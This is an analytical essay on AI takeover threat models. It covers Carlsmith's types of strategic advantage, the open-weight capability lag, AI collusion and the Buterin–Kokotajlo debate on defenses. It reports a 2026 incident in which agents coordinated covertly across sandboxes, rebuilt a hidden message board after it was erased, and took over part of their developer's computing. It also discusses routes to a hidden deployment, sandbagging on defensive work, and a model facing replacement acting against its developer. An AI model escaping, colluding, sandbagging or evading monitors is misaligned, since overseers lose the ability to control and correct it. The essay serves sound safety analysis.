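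Smaller failures continued to come to light in the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the earlier incidents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), METR reported several new gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring the same month. OpenAI said it had patched all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

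### Why escape and catastrophe can come apart

Getting past one company's security doesn't give a system the power to defeat anyone else. An escaped copy has to find computers, pay for them or steal time on them, and keep them running while their owners look for intruders. Its former developer can warn those owners what to look for. The July incident is a small example of an outside company with its own defenses reacting sooner than the developer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alarm. Hugging Face was only partly responsible for stopping the agents, since most of them had stopped simultaneously the day before, and 80,000 Hours reports that nobody knows why.

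A system does not need to escape if it already has the access that an escaped copy would have to gain, as a model in charge of a government's armed drones does. Shutting it down may still be possible, but much harder in practice. Staff can close a test environment in an afternoon with little disruption, but a developer may hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and power companies depend on because of a suspicion alone.

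Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the July incident, describes a route to takeover that begins inside the developer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), agents first set up a hidden deployment and weaken the security and monitoring that might reveal it. They then recruit newer, more capable models and try to make them loyal to the group. As the company hands over more of its work, the group gains control of developing later systems. By then, governments and armies may also depend on these systems, and the group could seize military power.

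Cotra thought in August that agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months, and that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to takeover. The percentage is an impression based largely on how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were, and most of the later steps have no precedent. But this route avoids much of the opposition that makes a direct attack look hopeless. Steckler's helicopters offer little protection if the army has already handed its planning and communications to the systems it would need to fight. If its monitoring worked, the developer could interrupt the sequence early, while everything was still running on its own computers.

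### Whether caught attempts will come first

If systems can usually get past their developers' security long before they can take over, developers will have time to catch some of them and learn from it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, discussed this in a 2025 exchange about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Both expect fairly continuous progress, but they disagree about whether it will produce a series of visible failures before a takeover.

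Barak expects that if AI systems develop a tendency to pursue hidden goals, the harm they do will grow over time and people will see it well before takeover is possible. Current systems aren't perfect at anything, so Barak sees no reason to expect them to be perfect at hiding their intentions. There will also be many copies, from several companies, and some would make mistakes. If 5,000 copies each had an independent 0.1% chance of giving themselves away, the chance that none did would be less than 1%. Copies of one model are far from independent, though, so a way of hiding that works for one may work for nearly all.

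Kokotajlo thinks progress will be too fast for that. He does not expect an AI system to scheme against its company, take over the datacenter or win the leadership's trust, and then get caught, before another system succeeds outright. Developers' tests will catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so each new model may look better behaved while the faults the tests miss get worse. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming raised a similar objection in the exchange, that observed misbehavior would tend to fall toward zero and this would look like progress.

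Much of the disagreement comes down to how good the odds must be before a system acts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and people catch every failure but change nothing afterward, the expected number of caught attempts before the first success is

(1 − *p*) / *p*

If systems attempt takeover when their chance of success is 10%, an average of nine attempts would fail before one succeeded. If they wait for a 90% chance, the average falls to about a ninth, so most likely none would fail first. Barak doubts that a model would hold back so that a later generation could take over. It would have to care only about takeover and identify with its successors closely enough to let them carry it out. Kokotajlo's order would require less patience if the odds rose from poor to excellent within a few months, since few systems would exist during that time.

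The July incident came after this exchange and fits Barak's expectation better. A large group of agents misbehaved, did limited damage and got caught, and some even gained control of part of their developer's computing. The incident differs somewhat from the case Kokotajlo had in mind, because the agents were trying to pass a test rather than keep control of the company. Cotra thinks they also didn't make much effort to hide from people, and therefore doubts that the next warning will be as clear.

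If Barak is right about the order, developers can learn from systems much like the dangerous ones. They can study how a system hid before it was caught, identify which monitor detected it, and test the repair on the next model. It then makes sense to release models gradually, report incidents quickly and work hard on detection. Kokotajlo agrees that repeated failures of this kind would give people several chances to learn how to control systems at that level of power, but notes that the lessons might not carry over to more powerful ones.

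In Kokotajlo's order, the evidence comes only from systems that were too weak to succeed or weren't really trying. Another participant in the exchange described how that could happen if scheming systems hide reliably above some level of capability but can take over only above a much higher one. Researchers could then study systems below the first level, which hide poorly, but their methods would have to work on systems above the second. Developers would need to strengthen their security before any system had seriously tested it, and perhaps delay more capable models without an incident to justify the delay.

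Even if failures do come first, developers have to recognize them. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents using an improvised message board, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed. They closed one known route and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up another board. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it responded far more strongly. It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and put much more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning.

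## Measured against rival AI systems

An AI system that escaped its developer would still be one capable system among many. Other companies run models of about the same strength, and anyone with enough computers can run an open-weight model, whose weights are published for download. If the people running these other systems use them to guard networks, the escaped system has to get past those systems as well. It crosses this danger threshold when it is far enough ahead of the others to defeat them, or when they don't oppose it.

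Rival AI systems are an unusual defence against an attacking system because they might not oppose it. They could do nothing during the attack or even help the attacker, whereas the worst a cap on outgoing data can do is fail. Even a system with no lead over its rivals might therefore cross the danger threshold.

### Four types of decisive strategic advantage

The four types in Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* differ in how many AI agents have to act and whether they have to act together.

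An AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent, so that takeover requires only that this one agent try. For example, a system might improve itself so quickly that within weeks no other system could find its copies or keep it out of a network.

A set of agents has a coordination advantage if they could take over by working together and are also able to work together. Imagine that one company's model runs a country's military supply lines, another's guards the power grid, and a third's monitors the other two. None could take over alone, but the three might with a common plan. The plan would fail unless every agent it depends on joined and coordinated, so people could prevent a takeover by denying the agents any way to coordinate, even if they couldn't change what the agents wanted.

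The two remaining types need no shared plan. Humanity could lose power because many agents seized it separately, perhaps while fighting each other. The agents have a short-term correlation advantage if people couldn't recover from all of these seizures happening within a short period. A war might trigger them by weakening society, which would make every agent more likely to succeed at the same time. One agent's open revolt might also prompt others to join, either for a share of the spoils or because they expected to be worse off after people put the revolt down.

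With a long-term correlation advantage, the same thing could happen over a longer period. A model might escape in one country and spread through that country's server farms. Six months later, a different model might do the same elsewhere, with no information about the first. Further escapes might follow until people had lost too much to recover.

People have more time to repair the damage when the escapes are spread out. If each one takes two months to clean up, people deal with one at a time on average when six escapes are spread over a year, but with all six at once when they happen in the same week. Carlsmith therefore considers a long-term correlation advantage easier to avoid than a short-term one. A short-term correlation advantage is harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because cutting the agents off from each other doesn't prevent it. But it leads to takeover only if many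 agents make the same choice at nearly the same time. That would be very unlikely if their choices were independent, though similar training could give them the same flaws.

### How far behind the rivals are

A unilateral advantage depends on how far the strongest system is ahead. Researchers usually measure this as a lag, the time between a leading model first reaching a score on some test and a follower matching it. Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Open-weight rivals matter here because their developers can't withdraw them, so a hostile system couldn't disable them all by taking over those companies.

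In December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* compared models' overall scores on an index designed to put old and new models on one scale. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did the same for hacking in October, using an index from Epoch AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes hacking tests that the UK government's testers had run themselves a few months earlier.

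| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best Chinese model) | Overall score | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (best American model) | Overall score | 177 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months | AISI |

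A model's lag changes over time and depends on the test used to measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how well a lagging model would handle unfamiliar tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

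Open-weight models don't seem to be catching up steadily with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average overall lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In hacking, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But GLM-5.2 came out too early to show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

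The leading companies are closer to each other. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch AI had found in May that an eight-point gap corresponded to about four months, and at that rate Google was about six weeks behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above October's best, which is a lead of about two and a half months. A single release can therefore give one of the top companies a lead, which the next release may erase.

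### Unreleased models

All these figures compare publicly available models, so they understate the lead of the strongest system. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated from a chart by METR that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. If those points are worth about as much as Epoch AI's, this adds two and a half months to Anthropic's lead. The best Chinese open-weight model would then be between five and six months behind Anthropic's internal models, and the best American open-weight model more than eight.

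The hidden part of the lead, which comes from unreleased models, could grow. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies had models they worried about releasing at all. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but also from people who might use it for defense. Many copies may still be running inside the company, where a rogue deployment would start.

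Two proposals would narrow this gap. Brinton would restrict laboratories to publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. Under either rule, outsiders would already have access to any system used to develop AI. Attackers would have access too, and the followers are already useful to them. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

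### Whether a few months' lead is enough

How far one model lags another on benchmarks doesn't show how likely it is to lose to that model, because benchmarks measure how well each model does on set tasks, not how it does against another model. AISI's simulated company network, for instance, had no active defenders. Running many copies of a lagging model might also make up for some of its weakness. AISI calculated that a long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could therefore run about 70 copies of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus 4.5. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the attack than a Claude model that was already behind the leaders seven months before, and extra copies wouldn't help against an attack that all of them miss.

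Opinions differ on how long a lead would be decisive. The programmer Vitalik Buterin expects the world's second-strongest AI to be able to put up adequate defenses. In his reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) fears that defenders six months behind would lose if AI systems were rapidly improving AI at the time. The stronger system might think of a strategy the defenders missed, or sabotage their preparations. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader.

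Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought a six-month delay seemed fine because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years, and so would a takeover. The disagreement is partly about what a takeover involves. If the leader needs factories and an army, it may not get far in the six months before the followers reach its present level. If it can win by hacking and persuasion, or by getting control of an existing army, it could finish in that time.

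The leader might also use its lead to stop serious rivals from appearing. Kokotajlo suggests that it could arrange a merger through political maneuvering, or help its company sell products so good that competitors go out of business. Even a rival only three months behind would offer no protection if it closed before catching up.

Even a close rival helps only if it is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as people intend. In Kokotajlo's view, at least one of the companies near the front would need such a system, but aligning it would probably set that company back by more than three months. On this view, the companies that keep up with the leader will tend to be those that skipped this work.

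### When only AI can restrain AI

Keeping rival AI systems strong may prevent a single system from dominating, but it may also leave people dependent on AI for protection. In a world of superintelligent AI agents, a bank might need one to stop another from hacking it. A company might need one to supervise an AI assistant whose behavior no person could follow, and a country might need an AI-run army to defend against another AI-run army. Carlsmith thinks that if AI development continues unabated, there will probably come a point when only other powerful AI agents can stop the strongest one from taking over.

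The difficulty follows from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the strength of the strongest agent, *b* the combined strength of the other agents, and *h* the strength of people with all the tools that aren't AI agents. The strongest agent is in check as long as

*a* < *h* + *b*

If people can't restrain the strongest agent without the other agents, then *a* is greater than *h*. That means *a* + *b* is also greater than *h*, so all the agents together could defeat people. Suppose *h* is 30, *a* is 40 and *b* is 60. The strongest agent acting alone loses to people and the other agents, who have a combined 90. If all the agents act together, they have 100 against people's 30. Adding more AI guards raises *b*, which restrains the strongest agent more firmly but also makes a possible coalition of all the agents more powerful.

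The other agents wouldn't have to join in. If they stood aside, the strongest agent would have 40 against 30 and win. They might stand aside because it had deceived them or offered them something, or because their owners had never told them to watch for it. This requires less cooperation than a joint plan, since each of the other agents only has to fail to guard against the strongest one.

Real strengths don't add up so neatly, and there are ways to avoid the argument's conclusion. Some AI systems aren't agents, such as a program that only flags suspicious network traffic. People can also use ordinary tools whose workings they can verify, and in some fields defense may be much easier than attack. Each of these raises *h*, and if *h* stays above *a*, people don't depend on AI agents to restrain the strongest one. But they are safe from all the agents together only if *h* stays above *a* +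 *b*, which is much harder to achieve.

Carlsmith adds the qualification that a set of agents strong enough to take over might have no way to coordinate. The agents guarding against the strongest one may have no communication channel that people aren't monitoring. Carlsmith considers research on this neglected and thinks that preventing coordination could be an important line of defense against systems only somewhat more capable than people. Preventing it looks much harder with highly superintelligent agents working in settings that people can't understand.

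The July 2026 incident is discouraging on this point, since OpenAI's agents found a way to coordinate from separate sandboxes, and did so again after losing their first message board. But all the agents were OpenAI's, so the incident is little evidence of whether Google's models would conspire with Anthropic's. It does suggest people shouldn't count a thousand copies of a model as a thousand independent guards.

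But copies of a model don't always hide each other's faults. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critics that helped weaker judges were copies of the models they criticized. Those critics faced no penalty for honesty, unlike a guard whose report would lead to the retraining of every copy, including itself.

### Whether AI systems would side with each other

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to cooperate with each other and leave people out. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, asked in an online exchange why a balance of power among many AI systems couldn't keep the law in force. Yudkowsky answered that such systems would form "a natural coalition that excludes mammals". They could make agreements by examining each other's reasoning, or jointly build a new system they all trusted. People, who need contracts and courts because they can't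 inspect one another's minds, couldn't take part in such agreements, so the balance of power would include only the AI systems.

D'Angelo compared the systems to lawyers. Prosecutors and defense lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers couldn't casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo answered that they wouldn't want to even if they could, and Yudkowsky said that building an AI that wouldn't want to is exactly the unsolved problem.

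The comparison has some force if it includes everyone who enforces the law. Police officers and soldiers together probably could overthrow most governments, and in most countries they don't. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of people's comfort with such groups rests on their members' good character. Soldiers have other reasons not to join a coup. They have families among the civilians, can't be sure who else will join, and need the country to keep functioning afterward. An AI agent might have no such family and no need for a functioning country. It might also be able to tell which other AI systems would join, if Yudkowsky is right that they could verify each other's intentions.

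Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can use many powerful AI systems without the systems colluding. People would give them bounded tasks, such as designing a component, drawing up a plan or looking for holes in another system's plan, and could use the results to build strong physical defenses before any dangerous system existed. The defenders would move first, could gather far more resources than a later adversary, and could limit what it obtained. The adversary could still make any plan, "but with limited effect".

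Yudkowsky thinks it is wrong to set AI systems to catch each other's deceptions, because this requires systems that are good at reasoning about minds and deceit. He thinks it would be safer to build one system that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds at all. The need for reasoning about minds and deceit is a drawback of using AI systems as guards, but it applies less to Drexler's designers and planners, many of which would have no need to think about other systems' intentions.

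Drexler's approach also depends on how independent the systems are. If ten guards each had a 30% chance of reporting a plot, and their choices were independent, the chance that none reported it would be about 3%. If similar training led them all to make the same choice, that chance would be 70%. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay, doubts that more companies would help much, because even hundreds would train their systems with similar methods and data.

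The same discussion also covered a case with several superintelligent systems, none of them aligned. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who took part, expected that the systems would be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils". A commenter, GideonF, replied that one of them might do better by making a deal with people. For example, if three systems split all future resources equally, each would get a third, but people could offer one of them 80% to help defeat the other two.

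If the coalition is certain to win and a system cares only about its expected share, it should take people's offer when the chance of winning with them and collecting the 80% is above about 42%, since 42% of 80% is about a third, its share in the coalition. The chance could be that high, particularly early on, when people still control most of the computers and weapons. But the offer has to be believable. Finnveden agreed that the coalition wasn't certain to form, but doubted that humanity would credibly promise away most of the future.

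Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine, so the system would betray them once they were no longer useful. It would tamper with any tools it offered them for verifying its good faith. Even a mathematical proof might exploit a bug in the program that checked it, or a mistake people predictably make in reading it.

This is a strong reason for people not to rely on a deal, but it doesn't show that the coalition would hold. A system that planned to betray people could gain more by leaving its partners too, because it could hope for everything instead of 80%. Its partners would know this and have the same temptation. The coalition is stable only if the systems can make credible promises to each other that they couldn't make to people, which again depends on Yudkowsky's claim that they could read each other's reasoning. Systems that couldn't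 do so might spend their strength fighting each other. People could still lose in that case, as they do with a correlation advantage.

One aligned system among the rivals would greatly improve people's position, because it could examine the others' offers and tools better than people can. Finnveden's prediction applies only where no such system exists. People would still have to identify the aligned system, and a misaligned one would have strong reason to pose as it.

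## Measured against everything a society with AI help can do

A hostile system that escaped its developer would face people equipped with AI tools as well as other AI systems. Engineers could fix the software it attacked, police could raid the building where it ran, and governments could cut the power or send in soldiers. The system crosses the widest of the four danger thresholds if it could defeat all of this opposition combined.

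People who argue about this threshold often mean different things by it. Some picture humanity without AI help. Others count the defenses already in place (deployed capacity) or all those people could build with existing AI tools (potential capacity). Suppose a hospital's software has 100 security flaws. Without AI, engineers would have fixed 10 of them by now. Existing models could find and fix 95, but the hospital has installed only 30 of the fixes. An attacker would face 90 open flaws if the hospital had no AI help, 70 with the fixes installed so far, and 5 if the hospital had used all the help available.

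Only deployed capacity can stop an attack that happens today. Potential capacity is still worth estimating because it suggests how far people could raise the danger threshold without inventing anything new. Deployed capacity is usually higher than what people could manage without AI, but it can be lower. If the hospital has replaced its security staff with an AI system that helps the attacker, it is less safe than it would have been with the staff.

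### Humanity without AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity by numbers alone. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the systems coordinate to do this, and that they include most of the systems people would turn to for help. Each system only needs to be able to do roughly what a skilled person could do while working remotely from a computer, so none has to be superintelligent.

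The estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. If training takes *T* operations and running one copy takes *r* operations per second, the computation used for training could instead run

*N* = *T* / (*r* × 31.5 million)

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Karnofsky bases the inputs on a report by Cotra, using 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ per second for running. That gives about 317 million copies, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could find ways to run more copies on the same machines.

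The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each copy needs the same computing power to run, 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took to train, would run only about 32,000 copies for a year. But a model that takes less computing power to train may also take less to run, and a large developer has far more computing power than one such training run uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a newer estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful future model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that computing clusters will be large enough for this by about 2027. One million copies at ten times human speed would match ten million people, at least on work that didn't involve waiting for something in the physical world.

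Karnofsky expects the systems to prepare for the obvious countermeasure, switching off their servers, by setting up a headquarters that is safe from shutdown. They might pay or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work while using them for something else. From there they could make money, develop weapons and recruit more people. The authorities might realize that something was wrong but not how serious it was, and hesitate to attack.

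A headcount gives little indication of how likely these steps are to work. Hundreds of millions of hostile remote workers would be alarming, but they would still have trouble with Steckler's helicopters. Karnofsky's case is stronger if people have already connected many robots and weapons to AI systems, which he expects because it will be profitable.

Karnofsky also considers whether a balance of power would result if many companies and governments had access to AI. Karnofsky answers that if the systems are willing to coordinate against people, what matters is their total number and resources compared with those of humans. This answer assumes that the systems are willing to coordinate, so it isn't evidence that they would be. If half of the 317 million copies kept working for people, the other half would face an equal number of copies and about five billion human workers. The estimate makes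 it plausible that humanity could lose without AI help, but it doesn't show what a society with that help could do.

Going without AI isn't safe either. If people restricted human-level AI to a few computers, a single escaped system would have almost no other AI to compete with for the world's plentiful unused computing power. Karnofsky borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks."

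### Whether everyone else would stand still

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, a single AI system called Consensus-1 comes to control most of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They infect almost everyone without causing symptoms, and then the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

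In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepted the scenario's fast pace for the sake of argument but objected that the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

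Buterin's most detailed example is disease. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people within hours that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. An outbreak grows only if each case causes more than one other on average. A measles case causes about 15 others where nobody is immune. Dividing 15 by 18 gives about 0.8, so the outbreak would die out.

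The calculation assumes that all three measures are in place. With cleaner air alone, each measles case would still cause almost four others. With everything except early warning, each case would cause 2.5, and early warning is the measure that a weapon designed to spread quietly is most likely to defeat. Buterin proposes monitoring the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences, since ordinary tests detect only the sequences they were designed for. That might well work, but only if the monitors are installed before the attack.

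The attacker could also plan around the defenses. Viliam, a commenter in Kokotajlo's online discussion of the essay, suggested that a superintelligent system might design a virus to pass through the one filter everybody had bought, make preparing for disasters look foolish, and keep a list of the people who had prepared anyway. Demski thought it was a mistake to focus on particular weapons, because a superintelligence would probably have a better plan than any that people can think of. This is hard to argue with, but it makes the threshold impossible to estimate, because a system that is assumed to get around any defense counts as dangerous whatever defenses society has.

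Buterin is more hopeful about hacking than most security experts. If only an attacker had a superhuman bug finder, they would find many flaws. But once such tools are widely available, developers can run them on every program before release, and attackers who use the same tools later should find little. Buterin supports this with a chart of falling bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, which is weak evidence. His reasoning is stronger, but it applies best to new software and less well to old systems that are rarely updated, such as a water company's pump controllers that have had no update since 2009.

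Buterin adds that the leading company in the scenario has 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI, thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If these couldn't write secure code for the machinery that keeps people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than it is in the scenario, and so less of a threat.

A hostile system might also persuade people that they don't need defenses. Buterin proposes giving each person an AI adviser that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. The adviser could be slightly weaker than the persuader and still help. Getting one to everybody in time would be very difficult, but he thinks it may be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

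These defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without being under Consensus-1's control. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments all come to rely on one supplier.

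Defenses that would probably fail could still deter an attack, according to Buterin, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose. Let *v* be the share of what it wants that the system would get without attacking. If failure would leave it with nothing, an attack makes sense only when

*P* > *v*

where *P* is the chance of success. A system that expects to get 80% of what it wants by waiting should attack only if its chance is above 80%. Modest defenses could bring the chance below that. But a system that expects its developer to delete it next month has a *v* close to zero, so almost any chance is worth taking. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes this point and cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who warned that a model facing replacement within months might act as soon as it had any chance at all. Deterrence therefore works best on systems that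 are already powerful and secure, and worst on the weaker ones that will probably come first.

### Who would control the defenses

Kokotajlo saw no contradiction in the scenario. In it, the two leading companies' AI systems and their derivatives develop almost all of the new technologies. He imagines that few independent competitors survive 2028, which leaves nobody else to build the filters or supply the slightly weaker advisers. The Chinese company's AI is nearly as strong, but it is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust it.

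Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of capacity to count. Buterin's strongest evidence is about potential capacity, because a world that can cure aging could certainly filter its air. Kokotajlo is asking what anyone other than the hostile system would actually deploy. We can't answer that from the technology in the scenario, because the same cure for cancer could come from twenty independent laboratories or from a single AI system that also controls the drones.

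Even if people ordered the defenses, they might not get good ones. Demski pointed out that in the scenario AI would develop all the defensive technologies, and that the best AI systems would be on the same side. If a defensive technology stood in the way of a takeover, those systems could fail to develop it or deliver a poor version.

Davidson thought people might be able to catch AIs holding back on defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Davidson doubted that the company would go to this much trouble and wasn't sure that it would work.

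Kokotajlo answered with a comparison to OpenAI. A company that cared about preventing concentrations of power would presumably invest in better ways of governing itself and lobby to make them compulsory. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI wasn't doing this, yet people couldn't agree that the omission showed bad intent. A hostile AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Some employees would be suspicious, but not enough to shut it down.

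Finnveden objected that a company has more power over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI, and argued that a company united in wanting defenses would be more like the US government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI to change, which would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed, but explained that the scenario assumes the leaders trust the AI and worry more about China, competitors and terrorists, while a few junior employees have doubts. The outcome then depends largely on whether the people in charge are suspicious enough to run tests like Davidson's. Better methods for judging an AI system's honesty would therefore also strengthen society's defenses.

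Even good defenses might not be enough to win. Kokotajlo agreed that they could prevent a sudden decapitation strike. But if France kept its power grid safe from hackers, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built in American and Chinese factories. Finnveden suggested that the US military could use AI from several companies so that no single system controlled every unit, though the systems might collude. Kokotajlo thought the government could do this but wouldn't, because it would slow the US in its race with China and the leaders would already believe that their AI was safe.

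Time is the other point of disagreement. Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lag matters little when physical construction takes years. That argument works best if the attacker needs to build more than the defenders do. But air filters also take years to install, and an attacker who needs no new factories could strike before the filters are in place.

Davidson concluded from Buterin's argument that if a slightly weaker AI can protect people, it may be enough for one laboratory to solve alignment even if others fail, and merging all AI development into one project would be a mistake. Kokotajlo also worries about relying on a single dominant AI, and agrees that slower progress would leave more room for defenses. But he thinks the world's most powerful AI systems at any given time have to be aligned, while weaker ones perhaps don't.

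Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, and predicted that the difficulties would appear in the details. For example, Buterin would have to explain who builds the loyal advisers if nobody has the skill to do so until 2028, when the hostile AI may already be undermining anyone who tries. A detailed scenario can still be wrong in many ways, but writing one forces the author to specify who builds each defense and when.

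### Why a friendly AI might not be enough

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even if the aligned rival exists and wants to help, it would fail in many situations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Attack may be easier than defense, and the friendly system may lack resources or the trust it would need from people. Some attacks may be impossible to stop once a hostile AGI exists, so that the only defense is to prevent anyone from creating one.

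The commenter Max Ra quoted a passage from Byrnes's introductory series that explains some of the imbalance. An out-of-control AGI can steal resources, lie to people, and start wars or blackouts, and it doesn't have to coordinate many people. A hostile system could release a virus without anyone's permission, but a friendly one trying to protect a city's air would have to persuade thousands of building owners to let installers in.

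Byrnes fears that people will trust a friendly system too little to let it act. In *AI 2027*, leaders make the opposite mistake and trust a hostile system too much. Both mistakes are possible because people can't reliably tell the two systems apart. A government that became more cautious to avoid trusting a hostile system would be more likely to stop a friendly one from acting.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme, and Byrnes considers all of them unlikely. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, rely on friendly AGIs that wouldn't accept correction, or build an enormous defense system after a catastrophe convinced them to.

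Buterin and Byrnes differ most over whether to protect the targets or stop the attackers. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" where possible, because a central authority that watched everyone for threats could itself fall under a powerful AI's control. Kokotajlo replied that armor isn't always practical, since societies can't give everybody body armor and instead deal with murder mainly by catching murderers. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers whether a loose coalition of AGIs and the people who direct them could use surveillance to prevent AGI from spreading. It also compares a world of many AGIs to the nuclear standoff, which humanity has survived so far, but with only nine participants.

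The choice of defense probably depends on the type of attack. A fix for a software flaw costs almost nothing to copy, so protecting software can be cheap. Protecting every building against every germ is much more expensive, and it is hard to imagine anything except another army protecting a city from a large army of drones.

### Deployed and potential defenses in 2026

Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, joined the discussion of it to ask why anyone expected defenses to arrive in time. Some people had developed psychosis through conversations with chatbots. If defensive AI always stayed ahead of harmful AI, he asked, why had nobody built an AI beforehand that could talk them out of it? Even after Covid-19, governments hadn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested massively in fast defenses.

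These are only two examples, and companies do build defenses that customers will pay for, such as spam filters. Still, the examples are a reason not to assume that people will deploy whatever they could build. Software security allows a better test, because AI has recently improved both attack and defense.

For much of 2026 the defenders seemed to be doing well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to expect a wave of fixes for security weaknesses neglected over decades in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). By September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in October, according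 to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

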